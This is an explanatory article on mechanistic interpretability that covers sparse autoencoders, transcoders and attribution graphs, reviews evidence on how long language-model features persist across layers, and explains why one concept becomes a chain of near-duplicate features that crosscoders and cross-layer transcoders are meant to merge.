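# Features that persist across layers, and why circuit tracing uses crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

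## What are layers, features and circuit graphs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers that share the same design. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what such a network computes between input and output. Circuit tracing, one of its methods, splits the network's activity on a single prompt into small units, ideally one per concept, and maps how these units affect each other and the final prediction. The same concept often appears in many layers, so the maps contain repeated units. Two tools from the AI company Anthropic, the crosscoder and the cross-layer transcoder, reduce this repetition by letting one unit span several layers.

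### The residual stream

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers that can be a few hundred long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token during training. Each layer of the transformer then adds to it twice. The attention layer adds information copied from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

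Neither step overwrites what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the additions into a single sum:

residual stream after layer ℓ = embedding + (attention output + MLP output) for every layer from 1 to ℓ

A layer reads the stream by taking dot products with it. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how far one points along the other.) The dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so whatever layer 3 added is still a separate term when layer 20 reads the stream. Layer 20 can therefore read it directly, without relying on the sixteen layers in between. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these direct connections as "virtual weights" between any two layers. The virtual weights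 are the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights, and they show how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote.

Information stays in the residual stream unless a layer deletes it by adding its negative. The same paper mentions hints of this in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Most of its analysis concerns toy transformers without MLP layers, but the 2024 paper *Talking Heads* found the same kind of channel in real language models. Early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from those subspaces. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has three dimensions.

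The stream has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it, though. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are about 100 neurons per dimension in the layers below and another 100 in the layers above. Each dimension is therefore unlikely to carry just one piece of information.

### Superposition

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

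In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a small network trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs that each had features pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

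Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This effect, called interference, does little harm as long as features are rarely active together. More dimensions also help, because a space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are not conclusive evidence for it, because Bricken and colleagues still found them in models trained in a way that rules out superposition. Circuit tracing can rely on a weaker assumption, that a sum of a few meaningful directions approximates the model's activity on any given token.

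### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second, much simpler network to find them. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a very plain version. They pick one place in the model, collect the activation vectors x that occur there over a large body of text, and run each one through two steps:

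c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The encoder first takes the dot product of x with each row of the matrix M, which is the direction of one feature, and adds a bias from b. ReLU then turns negative results into zero, giving c, a list of how active each feature is. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds the results to get x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x. Here the encoder and decoder share their vectors, but in many later designs each feature has a separate encoder vector for detecting it and decoder vector for writing it.

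Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the activities in c)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and α sets the penalty's strength.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three directions in a plane. Let the features be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others, with all biases at zero. Suppose A alone is present, at strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). The dot products of x with A, B and C are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns 2 × A = (2, 0), which reconstructs x perfectly even though three features share two dimensions.

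If A and B are both present at strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder finds the right two features but at half their strength, and the squared error is 0.25. If all three features are present equally, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish this from an input with no features.

One feature was active in the first case and two in the second. The average of this count over many tokens is called L0, and it is the usual measure of how sparse a dictionary (the whole set of learned features) is. Training penalises the sum of activities instead of L0 because a count does not change when an activity changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. Penalising the sum also shrinks the activities. With α at 0.1 and A alone present at strength 2, an activity of 1.95 gets a slightly better loss than the correct answer of 2. Partly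 to avoid this shrinkage, later designs use other rules, such as JumpReLU, which sets an activity to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. Researchers learn what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it, and then at what changes when they remove it. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect, since "s" often follows an apostrophe.

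Still, a feature in this sense is a product of a particular training run. According to Barez and colleagues, two runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, though broader clusters of meaning are more consistent between runs.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turned one set of features into another. To trace that, a researcher has to follow a feature's influence through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result changes with the input. Suppose a test on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP layer activates another feature after it. That test doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature would have any effect on it in a different sentence.

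Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), got around this by changing the training target. Their transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the *input* of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's *output*:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

prediction = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − prediction‖² + λ · (sum of the activities in z)

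The transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP layer. It is now called a per-layer transcoder, or PLT, because it covers a single layer.

The gain comes from putting this together with the residual stream. When a feature in layer 3 is active, the transcoder adds the feature's decoder vector to the stream, multiplied by its activity. That vector stays in the sum. A feature in layer 8 takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the whole sum, so the share that comes directly from the layer 3 feature is

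activity of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

This calculation doesn't involve any neurons. If the earlier feature's activity is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, it contributes 1.2. In another sentence its activity might be zero, making its contribution zero too, but the 0.4 comes from the trained weights and is the same for every input. Taking the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding likewise shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens were name endings like "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish surnames.

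Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a given L0, the transcoders preserved the model's predictions as well as the SAEs or better. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. They had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so it is safer to conclude only that the transcoders were no worse.

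### Circuit graphs

Once researchers can compute how features influence each other, they can trace a result back to its causes. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on a feature in layer 8 of GPT2-small without looking at any of the text that activated it. They took one token where the feature was strongly active and calculated which features in earlier layers contributed most. Two layer 0 features for semicolons contributed at the token itself, as did a layer 6 feature whose strongest inputs included those two. The other contributions came through attention from earlier tokens: a feature for years one position back, one for surnames two back, and one for an opening parenthesis six back. The researchers guessed that the layer 8 feature detects semicolons between references in an academic citation, and found they were right when they looked at the text.

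A circuit graph is a drawing of such a trace. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls its circuit graphs attribution graphs and builds them from cross-layer transcoders, but the method also works with per-layer ones. Each graph covers one prompt, and most of its nodes are active features, each at a particular token position. Other nodes represent the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, where a path can begin, and the model's scores for possible next tokens (the logits), where it ends. Error nodes represent whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A path can also begin at an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones because the dictionary doesn't explain where the unreconstructed part came from.

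An edge is the direct effect of one node on another, computed by the multiplication above. The edges into a feature add up to the input to its nonlinearity, so the graph gives a full breakdown of why the feature was active.

Attention complicates this. An attention layer first computes a pattern of how much each position should draw on each earlier one, then copies information between positions according to that pattern. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but the copying is linear once the pattern is set. Both research groups therefore run the model on the prompt, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed when they compute edges. Ameisen and colleagues also hold fixed the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream before each layer.

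Because the edges leave out how the model steers attention, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. For example, one prompt gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym. The model correctly continued with "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by steering attention.

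The graphs are also very large. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning the weakest nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour the graph accounts for by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers trained the first sparse autoencoders and transcoders one layer at a time, so each dictionary captures a feature only in the form it takes at that layer. Nothing links a feature in layer 10 to its counterpart in layer 11, even when both represent the same concept.

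## Does the same concept appear in many layers of a language model?

The residual stream can carry a concept through many layers of a model. Estimates of how many concepts persist this way vary widely, partly because researchers use different tests for whether two layers represent the same concept.

### Same direction or same inputs

When each layer has its own SAE, researchers have to work out for themselves which features correspond. They can compare two features' decoder vectors, which needs no text at all. Or they can run text through the model and check whether the two features are active on the same tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the two measures like this:

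decoder similarity = d₁ · d₂

activation similarity = average of (h₁ × h₂) / √(average of h₁² × average of h₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two features' decoder vectors, scaled to length 1, and h₁ and h₂ are the features' activities on the same token. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Activation similarity is 1 when the activities are always in the same proportion and 0 when the features are never active together.

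Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose a model has one direction for French text, and a dictionary splits it into a feature for French news and a feature for French poetry. The two features have the same decoder vector but are never active together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If two concepts always occur together at equal strength, but the model represents them in perpendicular directions, their features have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

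The proof concerns dictionaries for the same place in a model. Between layers, the direction test also assumes that a concept has the same direction in both layers, which it often doesn't. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures a concept's direction at each layer without a dictionary, as the difference between the average activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it. Across the layers where a concept forms, the cosine between its first and last direction averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. This change in direction is called feature drift, and a strict direction test between those two layers would count the concept as two unrelated ones.

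The test can also wrongly match features that differ. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) follows one SAE, for layer 6 of the small open model Pythia-160M, through its training. Matched decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.984 from one checkpoint to the next, and even the random starting vectors had a cosine of 0.895 with the final ones. Yet features with almost the same direction could be active on unrelated inputs.

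A third test removes each feature and compares how the model's output changes. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the output depends linearly on the activations, this causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by a cosine between the two features' effects on the output, so it can never be larger than the activation similarity. Two features that are never active on the same token therefore don't count as causally similar, however similar their directions are.

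### One dictionary for all layers

Researchers can avoid matching by fitting one dictionary to all the layers together. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* for BERT, a 12-layer Google model from 2018. They pooled the activation vectors from all the layers and learned one set of directions, so that adding a few of them together approximates any vector in the pool. For each direction, they computed an importance score at each layer by averaging its 1,000 largest activities there.

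The scores change smoothly from layer to layer. Some peak in the early layers and then fade slowly towards the end. Yun and colleagues interpret this fading to mean that the model keeps the feature while adding many others. Other scores rise gradually and peak after layer 6. A feature for consecutive adjectives starts to appear at layer 4 and becomes reliable at layer 8.

A feature's direction is the same at every layer, because all the layers share one dictionary, but the inputs that activate it can change. For example, one feature responds to the word "left" in every sense at layer 0. By layer 2, most of the examples that activate it most strongly are about leaving, and by layer 4 all of them are. Yun and colleagues tested this feature on a corpus with labelled parts of speech. Its activity at layer 4 separated the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision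 and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task.

This evidence is ambiguous because the 1,000 largest activities at layer 3 may come from different tokens than the 1,000 largest at layer 9. A smooth curve could mean that the concept stays active on each token for many layers, or that it appears briefly on each token, at layer 3 for some and layer 9 for others.

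Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Their multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on residual stream vectors from every layer, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. They trained it mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and expected features to become active at some layer and stay active.

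To test this, they treated a feature's activity as a distribution over layers. If a feature has activity 3 at layer 5 and activity 1 at layer 6, three quarters of its distribution lies at layer 5. They calculated the variance of this distribution, which measures how widely the activity spreads across layers, for single tokens and for 10 million tokens pooled. A feature that is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a pooled variance of 9 but a variance of zero on any one token.

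Real features were closer to this example than to the expected pattern. Pooled over tokens, a typical feature's variance was 54% to 88% of the variance of all features together. On a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's own pooled variance. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over its layers, middling values of 70% and 5% would mean that a feature's activity typically lies about three layers from its average layer when tokens are pooled, and about 0.6 of a layer away on a single token. A distance of roughly 0.6 could come from equal activity at two or three neighbouring layers, or from a mixture of many features active at one layer and a few that span many more. The mixture is more likely given the paper's heatmaps, where most features active on a given prompt are active at just one layer.

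The pooled spread grew with model size and with the number of features in the dictionary. Residual stream vectors at neighbouring layers were also more similar in larger models.

Lawson and colleagues suspected that drift made some features look less persistent than they were, because each feature in their SAE has one direction for all layers. They applied a "tuned lens", a learned transformation for each layer that converts its activations into roughly the form they take at the final layer, and expected features to be active at more layers as a result. The pooled figure instead fell to between 37% and 41% at every dictionary size, while the spread on single tokens rose modestly.

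The design probably understates persistence somewhat. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features for each token and layer, so a concept that is still in the residual stream but ranks 33rd or lower counts as absent.

### Matching features between separate dictionaries

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for matches between separately trained SAEs. They used the SAEs that Google had released for every layer of its 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B. Their method pairs every feature in one layer with exactly one in another, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the paired weights. Before matching, they multiply each decoder vector by its feature's activation threshold, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer. They then had a language model read short descriptions of the paired features and judge whether each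 pair meant the same thing.

From starting layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of meaning declined gradually and stayed substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, hardly any pairs were judged the same. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs, whose L0 varies greatly in the early layers, and matching did improve when they chose SAEs with more even L0. But this can't be the whole explanation, because matches remain poor for five layers after L0 becomes steadier. In the SAEs they used, L0 jumps between 59 and 141 over layers 0 to 4, then stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24.

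They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They swapped each feature active at one layer for its match in the next, and used the result in place of the next layer's real activations. From layer 10 on, this reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. But passing on the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier layer without any swapping worked at least as well, so the test mainly shows that the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next. Similarly, *Group-SAE* (2024) notes that SAE weights trained on one layer transfer to both earlier and later layers of the same model.

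Part of the decline over distance comes from the matching method. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares several methods for matching features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B between neighbouring layers, between the middle and last layers, and between the first and last layers. Its own method finds substantially more pairs of features with similar meanings in all three cases, and the older methods become less accurate when the layers are far apart. The five-layer figure may therefore be too low.

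*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examines where each feature comes from. For a feature in the residual stream after a given layer of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found the feature with the most similar decoder vector in each of three places: the residual stream before that layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. They ran the model on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of the three matches were active on the same token as the original feature. The layer had probably just passed the feature on if only the match in the earlier stream was active, and the feature was probably new if only the MLP match was active.

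In layers 0 to 5, many active features had no active candidate. The proportions were fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. The share of features that the layer only passed on began to rise at layer 16, and the share from the MLP alone fell after layer 18, so most features in the last layers came from the previous layer.

Laptev and colleagues then intervened at layers 6, 12 and 18, removing a feature's best match from the model's activations to see whether the feature would switch off. It switched off far more often than when they removed a random one of the five best matches, so the best match carries causal information. When both the earlier stream and the MLP had an active candidate, removing only one candidate weakened the feature less. This would make sense if the MLP was adding to a concept already in the stream.

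But comparing feature directions misses many other causal links. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a feature in the stream after layer 7 and a feature in the MLP output of layer 8 together predict a target feature in the stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88% of the 38,125 strong cases, the target had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both of the other features. A direction test with a threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62% of the strong cases.

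In Gemma-3-4B they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, and the gap was smaller, with 54% of the strong cases below 0.7 and 19% below 0.4. The search is designed to find places where an MLP changes a feature, so its results are a reason to be cautious about using direction to trace how features turn into other features. They don't measure how many features carry on unchanged.

### Counting the features that carry over

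Two studies counted matches in the same family of SAEs for GPT-2 small and got very different numbers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) matched features by their activations. They recorded every feature's activity on 10 million tokens and calculated the correlation between all pairs of features in neighbouring layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, reaching 80% in the later layers.

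Some of the features that passed were nearly identical. One chain of features for panic runs through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. But the automatic descriptions of these features vary from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". This variation is a reason for caution about studies that judge matches by such descriptions, including the count of "same" pairs in Gemma.

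Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were still in the residual stream but the next SAE had failed to learn them. If so, the features should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error. The researchers searched the error along the old features' directions and found no sign of them, though this search could have missed a concept whose direction had changed. They think the features may have split or merged. For example, a layer 2 feature for "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific text leads to a layer 4 feature for evidence in court.

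Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared features by direction and used a much looser threshold. They counted a feature as persisting if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the decoder vector of a feature in the next layer.

| Step between layers | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 13% of features persist | 17% |
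| 1 to 2 | 84% | 48% |
| Later steps | 60–70% | over 95% |

In GPT-2 small, an estimated 60–70% of features persist across a typical later step between layers when judged by direction, but under half, and in places only about 20%, when judged by activation. The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things and partly because the activation test has a stricter threshold. A cosine of 0.3 allows the two vectors to be 73 degrees apart, while a correlation of 0.95 requires nearly the same activity on every token.

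The Gemma figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that almost no pairs before layer 10 have the same meaning. One possible explanation is that nearly every feature in those layers has a neighbour that points in a broadly similar direction, but few neighbours are similar enough for the two features' descriptions to agree.

Some kinds of feature persist across layers more than others. Cho and colleagues focused mainly on features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". In GPT-2 small, the similarity between these features in layer 0 and their best match in layer 1 was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for other features. But layer 0 has 331 of these single-word features and layer 1 has only 17, so most did not stay specific to a single word.

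### Features that last only a few layers

Features do not always persist across layers, and there is a sharp break after layer 0. In GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, more than four fifths of layer 0 features have no close match in layer 1. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a change in the layers' role, since layer 0 mostly represents which token is present, before attention has brought in much information from other positions.

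A feature can also be concentrated in a narrow band of layers deep in a model. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) examines a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, that affects how the model handles conflicting knowledge. Its closest matches in neighbouring layers have similar decoder vectors, and adding those vectors to the stream has similar effects on the model's behaviour. Both the similarity and the effects tend to shrink with distance from layer 28. The paper estimates that the feature forms and works mainly in layers 26 to 29. One feature, chosen for its importance to one behaviour, can't show how common such narrow bands are.

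Layers also undo some of each other's work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that this happens several times on nearly all tokens during ordinary processing. Whatever a correction cancels does not persist, but a correction may remove an error and leave the underlying concept in place, so features can still persist across many layers despite frequent corrections.

The contrast is stronger in transformers outside language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, which are trained on the activity of genes in single cells. In Geneformer, only 2–3% of the features at any layer match one in the next layer by decoder direction, and 98.2% of the features in layer 0 appear in three layers or fewer. These models also have a residual stream, so the amount of persistence seems to depend on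 what a model has learned. Here too, some features could persist but go unmatched because their directions drift between layers, since the comparison uses only directions.

A feature can appear to persist across many layers because of how researchers measure it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (*fmxcoders*, 2026) found that when a crosscoder feature's decoder weights spread over more than seven layers, its activity depends on only about two layers.

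### How common persistence is

The clearest apparent conflict in this evidence is between the multi-layer SAEs, where most features on a given prompt are active at a single layer, and the long chains found by matching activations across separate SAEs. Both results could occur if a concept's direction drifts from layer to layer. A multi-layer SAE gives each feature one fixed direction, so when the concept's direction changes, a different feature represents it and the first one appears to stop. Separate SAEs can learn a new direction at every layer, and the correlation between their features can stay high because it depends only on when they are active. The modest increase in single-token spread under the tuned lens fits this explanation, but the pooled figure fell, so the lens did not solve the problem.

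Correlated activity is also the best evidence that a concept lasts on a particular token, since it compares two layers on the same tokens. By this measure, between a fifth and a half of the features in GPT-2 small pass almost unchanged from one layer to the next. The strict threshold makes this a cautious estimate. It also counts rare and common features equally, while a circuit graph contains only the features that are active on its prompt. The study of feature flow in Gemma 2 2B counted active features, and found that most of those in the last layers had an active match one layer earlier.

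Persistence across many layers is much less certain. If 65% of features survived each step, and each step were independent of the others, only 12% would last five steps. At 95% per step, 77% would. The steps are probably not independent, because some kinds of feature are more durable than others, so a minority could last much longer than these figures suggest. The direct measurements cover about five layers in the later part of Gemma 2 2B and six for the panic feature in GPT-2 small. None of them shows that a typical concept lasts from the first layers of a language model to the last.

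Features therefore often repeat between neighbouring layers of a language model, especially after the first few layers. A circuit graph with a separate dictionary for each layer should contain many short runs of near-duplicate features, and probably some longer ones.

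## Why does one concept become a chain of near-duplicate features in a circuit graph?

A concept can have features in many layers for three reasons. The residual stream carries its vector forward, later layers strengthen that vector, and sometimes several layers produce the concept together. How many duplicates appear in a circuit graph as a result depends on the dictionaries used to build it. An SAE on the residual stream describes everything the stream contains at one layer, while a per-layer transcoder describes only what one MLP layer adds.

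### Vectors that pass through unchanged

Suppose the MLP in layer 5 of a 24-layer model writes a vector for chess into the residual stream, and no later layer strengthens or deletes it. The vector is then part of the stream after every layer from 5 to 24. An SAE trained on the stream after any of these layers has to reconstruct the vector, so without a chess feature it would make an error on every token where the vector is present. If all 20 SAEs learn the feature, their dictionaries contain 20 copies of a concept the model wrote once. Shi and colleagues give this duplication as the motivation for dictionaries that cover several layers.

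Per-layer transcoders don't repeat the feature. The MLPs in layers 6 to 24 output nothing about chess, so only the layer 5 transcoder needs a feature for it. If a feature in layer 20 responds to chess, the graph shows one edge directly from layer 5 to layer 20.

Most of the evidence on how long features persist comes from SAEs on the residual stream, so it includes concepts that the model wrote once and never changed. These concepts add no duplicates to a transcoder graph, because a concept appears in several layers of that graph only if several MLPs wrote it.

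Carrying a vector forward unchanged in the residual stream also can't explain feature drift, because the vector keeps its direction. If a concept's direction shifts between layers, some layer must have added to the stream.

### Amplification

Before each attention or MLP layer, a transformer normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. The layer's input therefore reflects each vector's size relative to the whole stream. If the stream grows while a vector stays the same length, that vector makes up a smaller share of the input to later layers.

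The stream's length, or norm, usually does grow with depth. When a layer adds its output, the new length follows from this formula:

new length² = old length² + 2 × (old stream · output) + (length of output)²

If the output is perpendicular to the stream, the middle term is zero and the stream still gets longer. For example, an output 30% as long as the stream makes it about 4.4% longer. The stream only shrinks if the output points far enough in the opposite direction, so addition alone tends to increase the norm, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case in which every layer writes an independent vector of length 1. After L layers the sum is about √L long, and the next layer would have to write a vector of about that length to overwrite it.

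Ameisen and colleagues cite measurements by the researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner, who found this growth in several families of models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. If no later layer strengthens a vector, its relative size shrinks like this:

relative size after n layers = 1 / 1.045ⁿ

The vector keeps 64% of its original relative size after 10 layers, 41% after 20 and about a fifth after 36. If the layers added independent vectors of equal length, the stream would grow by a factor of only 2.9 between layers 5 and 41, compared with 4.9 at the measured rate. The difference is partly because later layers of GPT-2 XL write longer vectors than earlier ones. Shallower models can have the same problem, because their streams may grow faster per layer. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the stream grows roughly eightfold from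 the first layer to the last, so an unamplified vector would keep about an eighth of its relative size.

Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer research model. They repeat Heimersheim and Turner's conjecture that growth makes room for new information. To delete a vector exactly, a layer has to write the vector's negative at the same length. But the layer reads only the normalised stream, so its output can't depend directly on the vector's actual length. It is easier to write new information at a larger size, so that the old information becomes small by comparison.

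If later layers still use the old information, some layers in between have to amplify it by detecting the concept and adding more of its vector. At a growth rate of 4.5%, keeping the vector's relative size constant means adding 4.5% of its current length at each layer. After 36 layers the vector is 4.9 times its original length, so about four fifths of it comes from layers after the one that first wrote it. A per-layer transcoder needs a feature for the concept at every layer that contributes.

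A later layer could also compensate by giving the faint vector more weight when it reads the stream. Twenty layers later, the weights in that direction would need to be about 2.4 times as large. But larger weights also magnify interference from newer features, whose directions partly overlap with the old one and whose vectors have not faded. An MLP can avoid this by amplifying the concept early, because its nonlinearity can cut off weak interference before the MLP writes a stronger copy. Norm growth is therefore a good reason for a model to amplify concepts, but it doesn't prove that any particular concept needs amplifying.

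More direct evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who report that graphs built from per-layer transcoders contain features in many layers that perform the same function. Their graph for the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group shows one way this duplication can start. Attention copies information about each word to the last position, and MLPs there amplify it into features for the letters of the acronym.

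Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between what each whole layer of Meta's 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B adds and what the residual stream already contains, using ten school maths problems. A positive cosine suggests that the layer strengthens existing features, a negative one that it erases them, and one near zero that it writes something new. The cosine was close to zero in the first layer, positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle of the model, it turned positive again and the layers' outputs became much smaller relative to the stream.

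In this model, amplification seems to be concentrated in the second half, where each layer makes small additions to what is already there. But the average cosine combines everything a layer does. A layer might amplify the chess feature, erase another feature and write a new one, and the new one wouldn't affect the cosine. The pattern may also differ between models, since the study of feature flow suggests more carrying than amplification in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B.

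Some newer designs limit norm growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls this growth well known in transformers that normalise the residual stream before each layer, the usual arrangement, and lists several alternatives. One scales down the normalised input by a factor that depends on the layer's depth, another also normalises each layer's output, and a third splits the residual stream into several parallel streams. If models amplify concepts mainly to offset norm growth, transcoder graphs of models with these designs should contain shorter chains.

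### One concept from several layers

In ordinary superposition, several neurons in the same layer jointly represent a feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, suggest that these neurons can also be in different layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream makes this possible. Leaving out attention and normalisation, two MLPs in a row turn a stream x into

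x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x + MLP₁(x))

The second MLP reads x together with whatever the first one added. But suppose that the neurons that matter for some concept don't respond to that addition. For this concept, the result is then the same as

x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x)

Two MLPs side by side would produce this, as would a single MLP with the neurons of both. Lindsey and colleagues describe such layers as "almost parallel branches", with an extra connection that lets the first influence the second.

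For example, suppose a model has features for "red" and "square", each with strength 0 or 1, and needs a feature for "red square". A neuron that computes ReLU(red + square − 1) outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Layer 10 could have one such neuron that writes the new feature at half strength, and layer 11 could have an identical one that writes the other half. Neither neuron reads the other's output, so the two layers perform a single step of computation, and swapping the neurons would change nothing after layer 11.

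The same trick works on a larger scale. Suppose one MLP layer computes thousands of such combinations with fewer neurons than combinations, so that each neuron contributes to many results. If the inputs and results occupy separate parts of the stream, we could move each neuron to a randomly chosen layer and still get the same results at the end. At a middle layer, however, the stream would contain only partial sums, and many results would not yet be separable from each other. A dictionary for that layer might learn features that correspond to no concept.

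Lindsey and colleagues think cross-layer superposition is natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. A one-step computation can use neurons anywhere between the layer where its inputs become available and the layer that uses its result. In a model with dozens of layers, that range can be wide.

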